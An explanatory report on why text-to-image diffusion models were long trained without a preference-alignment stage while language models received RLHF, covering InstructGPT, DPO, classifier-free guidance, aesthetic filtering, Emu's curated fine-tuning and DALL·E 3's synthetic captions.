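# Why text-to-image diffusion models were left without a preference-alignment stage while large language models received one

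## What is a preference-alignment stage, and how is an image model trained without one?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Since about 2022, the leading kind has been the diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. A large language model responds to a prompt with text, which it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

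Large language models and text-to-image diffusion models both begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to imitate a very large collection of material from the web. A preference-alignment stage is further training that uses people's judgements of the model's own outputs, or a score learned from such judgements. From 2022 on, the developers of leading language models added this stage. They showed people several of the model's answers to the same prompt, recorded which ones they preferred, and trained the model on those judgements. Most image models released in the same years had no such stage.

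### The recipe for language models

Pretraining a language model means training it to predict the next token. Given the beginning of a web page, the network outputs a probability for every token that could follow, and training raises the probability of the token that did follow. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to that text. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for the output, $x_i$ for its $i$-th token and $\theta$ for the network's weights. Then

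$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c)=\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i\mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A language model trained to imitate web pages may not be a good assistant. A web page that opens with a question may continue with five more, so the model may respond to a user's question in the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address it, they trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further, in three steps, to produce InstructGPT.

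The first step was supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations. The model was still learning by imitation, but from better examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone is not a preference-alignment stage, because nobody judges the model's own outputs.

In the second step the contractors ranked the model's own answers, between four and nine of them per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs (two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the better one), and ranking nine yields 36. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(c,x)$. The usual bridge between such numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability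 that a person prefers output $x^a$ to output $x^b$:

$$P(x^a \succ x^b\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(c,x^a)}}{e^{r(c,x^a)}+e^{r(c,x^b)}}=\sigma\big(r(c,x^a)-r(c,x^b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose one answer scores 1.0 higher than the other. Then the chance that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. Only the gap counts: scores of 5 and 4 predict exactly what scores of 1 and 0 predict. (This left Ouyang and colleagues free to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.)

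Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable. For a pair in which people preferred $x^w$ (the winner) to $x^l$ (the loser), the loss is $-\log\sigma(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l))$. The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores 1.0 higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1.0 lower. Disagreement among labellers limits how reliable the resulting score can be. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose choices were not used in training with 69.6% accuracy.

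The third step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. Researchers call the combination of the second and third steps reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big).$$

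The first part is the average score of the model's own outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model made after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the outputs of the model being trained. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from, so the model being trained can get meaningless high scores if it moves too far from them. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

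This objective has an exact solution, which helps in seeing what the stage can and cannot do:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the objective can be rewritten in terms of $p^*$ as $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p_\theta$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

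The ideal result of this stage is the starting model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes this re-weighting stronger. For example, if the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is 1.0 higher, B's share rises to 23% with $\beta=1$, 45% with $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$. The stage only re-weights outputs that earlier training made possible, so an answer the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward.

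Re-weighting had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that they had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. But labellers who had contributed no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

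RLHF is an awkward procedure, with several networks in play and constant sampling from the one in training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). They solved the formula for $p^*$ for the reward:

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

The constant $Z(c)$ is very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(c)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no reward model at all:

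$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

Each DPO training step raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, DPO did as well as RLHF or better on language models of up to 6 billion parameters. Computing the loss for each pair requires the likelihoods of both complete outputs under two models, four in total. For a language model, these can be computed by the multiplication described above, but there is no comparably efficient way to compute them for a diffusion model.

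### The recipe for image models

The version of diffusion on which later image models build comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It starts by spoiling images. Take a training image $x_0$ and a quantity $\epsilon$ of random noise of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

As the step number $t$ increases from 1 to 1,000, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01, and the mixture is effectively noise.

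The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the mixture and the step number and has to say what the noise was. Training repeats one short routine: draw an image from the collection, draw a step number at random, draw noise, mix, let the network guess the noise, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error. For a text-to-image model the network also receives the caption $c$, so that the loss reads

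$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,\epsilon,t}\;\big\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,\big\|^2.$$

Generation runs the other way. The sampler begins with pure noise $x_T$ (with $T=1{,}000$) and repeats the update

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the ratio of $\bar\alpha_t$ to $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. Each such denoising step removes a little of the noise that the network thinks it sees and adds back a smaller dose of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$, except at the last step. After 1,000 passes an image is left. Later samplers manage with far fewer.

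Ho and colleagues derived the squared error from a bound on the likelihood of the training images, then dropped the weights that the derivation attaches to the different noise levels. The unweighted loss gave a slightly worse likelihood but much better pictures. On a standard set of small images, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17. So image researchers were willing quite early to change the objective to get better-looking images, but they did it by adjusting a formula and checking an automatic measure, without using human ratings in training.

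*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that became standard for generating images from captions. The first step is to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller array and restore it. The diffusion model then works on the compressed arrays, which takes much less computation. A transformer turns the caption into a list of vectors, and the denoising network uses them through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on the words relevant to it. The text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web.

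No one looks at the model's own pictures at any point in this procedure. The target in each training step is the noise that the training program has just drawn. The image comes from the web, and the caption is whatever text came with it. If half the pictures with a certain caption are badly framed, the objective trains the model to frame half its pictures for that caption badly. Next-token prediction likewise trains language models to reproduce the bad answers in their data, and the preference stage was a way of dealing with that problem.

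### Two meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" has two meanings in the literature on image models. It can mean alignment with people's preferences, as it does for language models, or "text-image alignment" (prompt faithfulness), which means that the picture shows what the prompt describes. Given the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", many people might choose a crisp, well-lit but unfaithful picture of a blue cube on a red sphere over a muddy one with the colours right. A preference label combines faithfulness with beauty, realism, correct anatomy and whatever else the person cared about at the time.

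A single abstract can use "alignment" in both senses. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to align diffusion models with human preferences and reports gains on preference, aesthetic and "prompt alignment" metrics, the last of which concern only faithfulness to the prompt. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) mixes the two senses more thoroughly. Its method takes a captioned image, has a language model write a similar but wrong caption, and trains the image model to favour the right caption over the wrong one. The paper presents this as preference alignment without preference data. It may well be a good way to improve faithfulness, but it lacks the defining feature of a preference-alignment stage, because no person has judged any of the model's outputs.

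The distinction matters less for language models. Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and helpfulness mainly meant doing what the user asked. Their main measure was which answer the labellers preferred. An answer that ignores the question usually loses, so preference labels for text carry a good deal of information about faithfulness. It is less clear how far this holds for images.

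### The puzzle and its limits

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) notes that language models owe much of their progress to a two-stage process, and calls its extension to image models "relatively under-explored". *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) states that text-to-image diffusion models "typically adopt a single-stage training approach" on captioned images from the web, while language models go through two stages.

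Text-to-image diffusion models are "single-stage" only in the loose sense that the typical model had no stage in which people's judgements of its own pictures were used to update its weights. Rombach and colleagues describe two phases of training, first the autoencoder and then the diffusion model. Many builders also trained further on curated images, or relied on guidance, a sampling rule that exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

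"Single-stage" is also out of date as a description of the whole field. It fit better in 2022 and 2023, when the works that Li, Xu and colleagues cite for it appeared. By the end of 2024, *ArtAug*, a paper on improving image generators, described training on human preferences as the principal method for improving image quality. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey that has since been updated, reports that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied a version of DPO to their large base models. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) sorts just one family of reinforcement-learning methods for image generators into three lines of research. Research papers don't establish what companies do to the models they sell, however.

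The gap in alignment research is also smaller than the raw paper counts suggest. Liu and colleagues counted papers on Google Scholar in January 2026 and found that 93.5% of alignment studies concerned language models and 6.5% diffusion models, a ratio of about fourteen to one. But in the same survey, language models accounted for 89.4% of all papers on the two kinds of model, and diffusion models for 10.6%. If the two counts cover comparable bodies of work, a paper on diffusion models was about 60% as likely to be about alignment as a paper on language models.

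This report explains why image models were slow to adopt a preference stage. The InstructGPT paper described its training method step by step in March 2022, but for roughly the next two years the typical new image model was still trained without such a stage.

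## Did image models need the stage as much as language models did?

Image models needed a preference stage less than language models did, because a pretrained image model already attempts what its users ask for, while a pretrained language model often doesn't. This explains some of the delay, but not all of it, since the images still had many faults that people's judgements could have helped to correct.

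### The same request to two pretrained models

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a request, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose prompts that would show the difference, but they did not choose among the outputs. GPT-3's response is quite reasonable as the continuation of a web page. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

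Suppose someone gives a pretrained text-to-image model the prompt "a frog arrives in ancient Greece by time machine". The model can only produce pictures, so it can't respond with more prompts. It will probably draw a frog and some columns. The frog may have five legs and the time machine may be missing, but the picture is still an attempt at the request.

The difference comes from the form of the training data. An image model trains on pairs of images and captions, and its network receives the caption through a separate input, the $c$ in $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. When someone uses the model, their prompt takes the caption's place. A pretrained language model has no separate input for a request, so it continues the prompt as it would the beginning of any other text.

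This explains why language models needed some further training, but not why that training had to involve preferences. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced labellers' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 from 85% to 71%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the score gap fell from about 1.7 to 0.9, so the examples closed roughly half of it. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer requests, yet InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a model that had received only this training. Since both models had learned to answer, most of what the rankings added was presumably better answers, and image models could have used better outputs too.

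OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. Users of image models had a similar difficulty. One prompt reproduced in *Human Preference Score* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) asks for a blonde woman and a cat on a bench, then adds a painter's name, several styles and "trending on cgsociety", a reference to a website for digital artists. That last phrase describes nothing in the scene. If it helps, that is presumably because similar words appeared beside admired pictures on the web. The user is writing an imitation caption to get a better picture, much as GPT-3 users wrote imitation web pages to get an answer.

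### What pretraining left wrong

Web captions are often poor substitutes for users' requests. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. More than half of the images contained printed text, and about 15% of all caption words repeated words printed in the image. A caption that copies the lettering on a book cover labels the cover well, but it gives the model little practice in turning a description of a scene into a picture.

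Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, made this the starting point of their case for training image models on preferences. They argued that pretraining data are noisy and differ from the prompts that users write, and they listed four faults in the resulting images:

- The image does not show the numbers, properties or relations of objects that the prompt describes.
- People and animals have distorted, incomplete or duplicated body parts.
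- The style departs from what most people find attractive.
- The content is violent, sexual, discriminatory or otherwise harmful.

These faults probably have different causes. A model that produces dull or harmful pictures may do so because it has learned its data well. Few photographs show a person with three arms, so a model that produces malformed bodies has failed to learn its data, and more or better pretraining might be enough to fix that.

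Xu and colleagues wrote that better architectures and pretraining data alone would hardly solve the problems with image models. But this was a premise of a paper that introduced a preference score and a way of training on it. In the following years, builders of image models made considerable use of cleaner data and better captions.

There is better evidence that users noticed the faults. Wu and colleagues reported that users usually had to pick through the results to avoid awkward limbs and facial expressions. They collected 25,205 choices that 2,659 people had made among images from Stable Diffusion. The chosen images scored 16.27 on the Inception Score, an established automatic measure, and the rejected ones scored 16.23, which was not a significant difference. Developers who relied on such measures could easily have underestimated how much needed fixing.

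### Why captions teach counting and position poorly

The way people write captions partly explains the first fault on the list, unfaithful images. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) looked at 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled the objects exhaustively. The average photograph had 8 main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes such omissions to people's general habit of conveying as much as possible in few words. Someone who posts a holiday photograph may write "kids at the beach" but is unlikely to write "three kids to the left of a red bucket", since anyone can see that.

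Training on the short caption doesn't help a model connect the word "three" with three children, or "left of" with a position. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) found that only 0.2% of LAION-2B captions contained common spatial prepositions such as "under" or "left of", after excluding uses like "under $25". Some of those were still ambiguous, such as a caption describing star trails above and below the celestial equator, which isn't visible in the picture. *Getting it Right* (2024) counted a broader set of 11 spatial relations and found about 6 mentions per hundred LAION captions, against 21 per hundred in COCO, a much smaller collection. Both LAION figures are low, and they don't conflict because they are based on different word lists.

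The imbalance also appears in the generated images. *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) compared how well Stable Diffusion handled each relation in six pairs of opposites, such as "taller" and "shorter". In five pairs, the model did better on the relation that LAION-2B captions mention more often. The exception was "right" and "left", which are about equally common in the captions and between which the model showed very little bias.

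A correlation like this can't establish that the captions cause the errors. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) started from a similar correlation in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* Stable Diffusion 3 draws a given number of objects more reliably if that number appears more often in LAION-2B captions. To test whether frequency was responsible, they trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-rendered scenes of coloured spheres and cubes. Every image had a correct label, and the researchers controlled how often each number, colour combination and direction appeared. In the skewed version of their largest dataset, the most common class had 22,550 of the 100,000 images and the rarest had 3,000.

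The skew made little difference. The models reached more than 90% accuracy on colours and directions even when some classes were rare. Counting accuracy was nearly perfect with 2,000 training images, which the models had largely memorized, then dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images and recovered with 100,000, again mostly regardless of skew. Crowding mattered more than skew. Adding objects to the colour and direction scenes lowered accuracy with 10,000 images, and confining the objects to fixed regions made counting much easier.

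So rare number words are probably not the main reason that image models miscount. But the experiment does not rule out web captions as a cause. Its most common class was only 7.5 times as frequent as its rarest, whereas Jeong and colleagues found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of" in LAION-2B. The experiment also gave the correct number or direction for every training image, while a typical web caption leaves it out.

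Another of their experiments bears more directly on the need for a second stage. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on a small set of images whose captions gave the number of objects. The denoising loss kept falling while counting accuracy got worse, plausibly because a picture of six apples differs only slightly in pixels from a picture of five, so the loss can improve for reasons unrelated to the count. A person comparing the two pictures with the prompt would catch the error, but so would a program that detects and counts apples. For counting, then, an image model may need feedback on its outputs without needing human preferences.

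### The cost of a bad picture

Early image products made it easy to discard bad pictures. When OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E to a wider public in July 2022, each prompt returned four images. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists a price of \$15 for 115 prompts, or about 13 cents for each set of four. Midjourney, another image generator, also returns a grid of images for each prompt. Its documentation describes buttons for taking an image out of the grid, making variations of it, and running the prompt again. The choices that Wu and colleagues collected came from a similar bot for Stable Diffusion on the chat service Discord, and 94% of them were among four images.

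A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a model draws the right number of apples in one picture out of four. If the pictures are independent, a set of four contains at least one correct picture 68% of the time. Now suppose instead that a preference stage re-weights the model's outputs, with correct pictures scoring 1.0 higher and $\beta=0.5$. The share of correct pictures rises from 25% to 71%. The user's glance at four pictures from the original model is worth about as much as the whole preference stage is for a single picture. (With both, the chance of at least one correct picture is over 99%, so a grid doesn't make the training pointless.)

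Choosing from a grid also accommodates differences in taste. People who tried to predict which image another user had picked were right 42% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing. A model trained on average preferences could not have satisfied all of those users, but a grid of four pictures at least let each of them pick the one they liked best.

Bad answers from a language model are harder to discard than bad images. Reading four answers takes longer than looking at four pictures, and a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that only an informed reader would spot. InstructGPT confidently explained the purpose of a list in a short computer program, but Ouyang and colleagues admit that the explanation "isn't quite correct". It also offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. On tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should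 come from the prompt, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. These rates don't measure how often an ordinary reader would have noticed. People probably overlook false sentences more often than extra arms in a picture, but that is an inference.

Discarding has limits for images too, because it works only if one of the pictures is good. If the model gets a difficult prompt right 5% of the time, four pictures include a correct one just 19% of the time. Each rejected picture also takes as much computation as the one the user keeps, and Xu and colleagues gave the expense of generating and filtering many images as a reason to train the model itself. There is also no direct evidence that the grids made developers feel less need for a preference stage. OpenAI presented its four images as a product feature and did not connect them to the model's training.

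Harmful images are the clearest exception to the argument, because a user has to see a shocking picture before discarding it, and someone who wants a deceptive picture will keep it. Bias is even harder to remove by discarding pictures. If a model draws almost every chief executive as a white man, each picture may be acceptable on its own, and the fault appears only across many of them. OpenAI used content filters against harmful images and a separate technique, applied outside the model, to vary the people shown when a prompt such as "CEO" gave no race or gender. A preference stage might not have done better. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no such advantage without that instruction, and it was no less biased on the two tests Ouyang and colleagues ran.

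## What did builders of image models use instead?

Builders of image models used several methods that took fewer resources. They applied guidance during sampling, selected better training images, rewrote captions, picked the best of many outputs, and added filters to the finished system. Guidance probably had the largest effect, and its mathematics is close to that of RLHF, but none of these methods trained the model on its own bad pictures.

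### Guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the version of guidance that became standard. It needs a small change to training. For a random 10% or 20% of training images, the training program replaces the caption with a blank, written $\varnothing$. The network then learns to predict the noise both for a particular caption and for images in general. At each denoising step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with the blank, and combines the two predictions:

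$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$, the blank prediction cancels out and the sampler uses the model as trained. At larger values, the sampler amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the prediction.

This has an interpretation in terms of probabilities. In a well-trained model, the predicted noise is proportional to $-\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)$, the direction in which the noisy image becomes less probable fastest. Adding and subtracting such predictions therefore corresponds to multiplying and dividing probabilities. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting distribution at each noise level, and Bayes' rule turns it into a simpler form:

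$$\tilde p_t(x_t\mid c)\;\propto\;p_t(x_t\mid c)\left(\frac{p_t(x_t\mid c)}{p_t(x_t)}\right)^{s-1}\;\propto\;p_t(x_t\mid c)\;p_t(c\mid x_t)^{\,s-1}.$$

The last factor contains $p_t(c\mid x_t)$, the probability of the prompt given the image, so guidance shifts the model towards images from which the prompt is easy to recognize.

RLHF ideally produces a distribution proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\exp(r(c,x)/\beta)$. Guidance has the same form, with $r=\log p(c\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(s-1)$, where $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=7.5$, $\beta$ is about 0.15, which re-weights the distribution strongly.

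For example, suppose two images are equally likely given the prompt, and the probability of recognizing the prompt from the image is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Without guidance, each gets half the weight. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the ratio of their weights is $1.5^{6.5}$, or about 14, so the first image gets about 93%.

Unlike RLHF, which bases its reward on human comparisons, guidance uses a recognition probability derived from the model's own predictions. Suppose that two pictures of a waving woman are equally likely and equally easy to recognize, but one has six fingers on the raised hand. Guidance leaves them equally likely, although almost anyone comparing them would reject the six-fingered one. Guidance also carries over the model's misunderstandings. If the model has learned little from web captions about the difference between five apples and six, guidance adds little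 weight to the picture with the right number.

The formula is exact for the noisy images at each level, but not for the finished ones. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) worked out a case in which each "image" is a single number. The numbers that fit the prompt have a variance of 1, and all numbers together have a variance of 2. At a scale of 7.5, the tilted distribution of finished images would have a variance of 0.24. According to their formulas, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step produces a variance of 0.14, and one that adds none produces 0.011. Guidance in this case therefore narrows the outputs more than the tilt alone would, so the 93% in the example above is only a rough indication.

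The tilt also doesn't fully explain why guidance improves pictures so much. Bradley and Nakkiran note that without guidance, even large models tend to produce incoherent pictures that don't fit the prompt, and that it is unclear why. A model with perfect predictions would not have this problem. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute the effects of guidance to the network being much worse at generating images without a prompt. On that view, the difference between the predictions with and without a prompt points from a worse model to a better one. Guidance would then be a crude signal to avoid whatever the network draws without a prompt. That signal may remove much of the general incoherence, but it has no particular connection with what people dislike.

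Guidance also makes the images less varied. Ho and Salimans measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, using two metrics. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier can label the generated images confidently, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated images are from real ones.

| Guidance scale | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
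|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 5.0 | 421 | 21.5 |

A little guidance improved both measures. More guidance made the images easier to recognize but less varied, and strong guidance saturated their colours. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where parts of the data are already underrepresented.

Users seem to have preferred images made with high guidance, even though high guidance worsens FID. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) logged the choices that people made between pairs of images in a web app. When both images came from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, people usually chose the one made at a guidance scale of 9 over the one made at 3. The researchers suggest that people like the more vivid images that high scales produce.

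So guidance moved pictures towards what people preferred without any preference data. Ho and Salimans describe it as a one-line change to training and another to sampling, though running the network twice roughly doubles the computation for each picture. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted it. Developers could still use human judgement to choose the guidance scale, but a single number can't encode a person's reasons for rejecting a particular picture.

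### Better training images

Guidance only re-weights what a model has learned, so builders also changed the training data. The simplest way was to leave out unattractive images. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes both the web collection that includes LAION-2B and a subset of 120 million "aesthetic" images, about 2% of the whole. A simple predictor selected them by scoring each image's looks. It works on the output of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its description get similar lists.

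*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this subset. Others used the same predictor to select images for companies' internal datasets and to evaluate image models, so one small predictor had considerable influence over the standard of beauty used in building image models.

Filtering acts as a very coarse reward in the RLHF formula, because it leaves the probability of images above the cut-off unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Filtering has two weaknesses as a substitute for people's judgements of a model's outputs.

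The aesthetic score may not match what users want. Kirstain and colleagues tested whether the aesthetic predictor could tell which of two generated images a user had chosen. It was right 56.8% of the time, exactly the rate for random guessing under their scoring rule, which gives partial credit for ties. The predictor can still be useful as a filter, because telling a good photograph from a blurred product listing is easier than choosing between two polished pictures of the same thing. But it takes only the picture as input, not the prompt, so it can't detect when a beautiful picture shows the wrong subject.

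The other weakness is that filtering happens before the model produces anything. Malformed bodies are rare in web photographs, so the filter has little to remove, but the model may still draw them.

Meta went further with selection by people. For *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1.1 billion images and then continued its training on just 2,000. They began with billions of candidates. Automatic filters for offensive content, visual appeal, printed text and match with the caption reduced these to a few hundred million, and further signals such as the number of likes reduced them to 200,000. Annotators then cut the pool to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000. The specialists had to consider, among other things, whether each image was one of the best photographs they had ever seen of its subject. The researchers then wrote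 new captions for the chosen images.

After this second phase, annotators found Emu's pictures more appealing than the pretrained model's in 82.9% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts, and less appealing in 15.4%. On prompts based on real users' requests, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%.

Very few images were enough for most of the gain. Dai and colleagues compared versions of their model with Stable Diffusion XL:

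| Images used in the second phase | Wins on visual appeal | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 30.4% |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, the first 100 images account for about 80% of the improvement. A model probably could not learn to make attractive pictures from 100 examples if it could not already make them. Dai and colleagues also say that the pretrained model could already produce such images, and that the extra training restricted it to a high-quality subset of its outputs. RLHF works in a similar way.

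On the same scale, Emu's lead over its pretrained version on the standard prompts is about 1.7, about as large as InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. If a team could get that much from 2,000 photographs, it had less reason to collect tens of thousands of rankings. But the comparison favors Emu, because its annotators judged visual appeal without seeing the prompt. When annotators judged faithfulness to the prompt, Emu won 36.7% of comparisons on the standard prompts, lost 21.0%, and tied the rest. Dai and colleagues attribute even this smaller gain to the new captions.

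Emu's second phase was supervised fine-tuning, like the first step of InstructGPT's training. InstructGPT then improved further through training on rankings of its own answers, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether a preference stage would have improved Emu as much.

There is reason to think that preference alignment would have added something, because fine-tuning shows the network only noisy copies of excellent photographs. Its own sampler may produce a half-finished figure with a third arm, but fine-tuning never shows the network that figure and marks it as a mistake. A preference pair does this by placing the bad picture next to a better one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that problems from pretraining may persist, for example with objects that the model did not learn well enough.

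### Better captions

OpenAI improved the training captions for DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed incomplete and irrelevant web captions for images that didn't match their prompts. They built a captioner, a language model that receives CLIP's numerical representation of an image and describes the image in words. They trained it further on long, detailed captions, then used it to write a new caption for every image in the training set.

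To test the effect, they trained three otherwise identical image models on the same images. One used the original captions, one used short synthetic captions for 95% of its training examples, and one used long synthetic captions for 95%. They then used CLIP to score how well the outputs matched captions. Both models with synthetic captions scored slightly better than the first on ordinary captions and much better on detailed ones. Scores rose with the share of synthetic captions throughout the range they tried.

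A model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but users write short ones. OpenAI had its language model, GPT-4, expand users' prompts, so they no longer had to learn to imitate captions themselves, as users of earlier models did. On a set of difficult prompts, this raised the share of pictures that an automatic judge marked correct from 70.4% to 81.0% for DALL·E 3, but only from 49.0% to 52.4% for DALL·E 2. The judge was no better than chance at some tasks, including counting.

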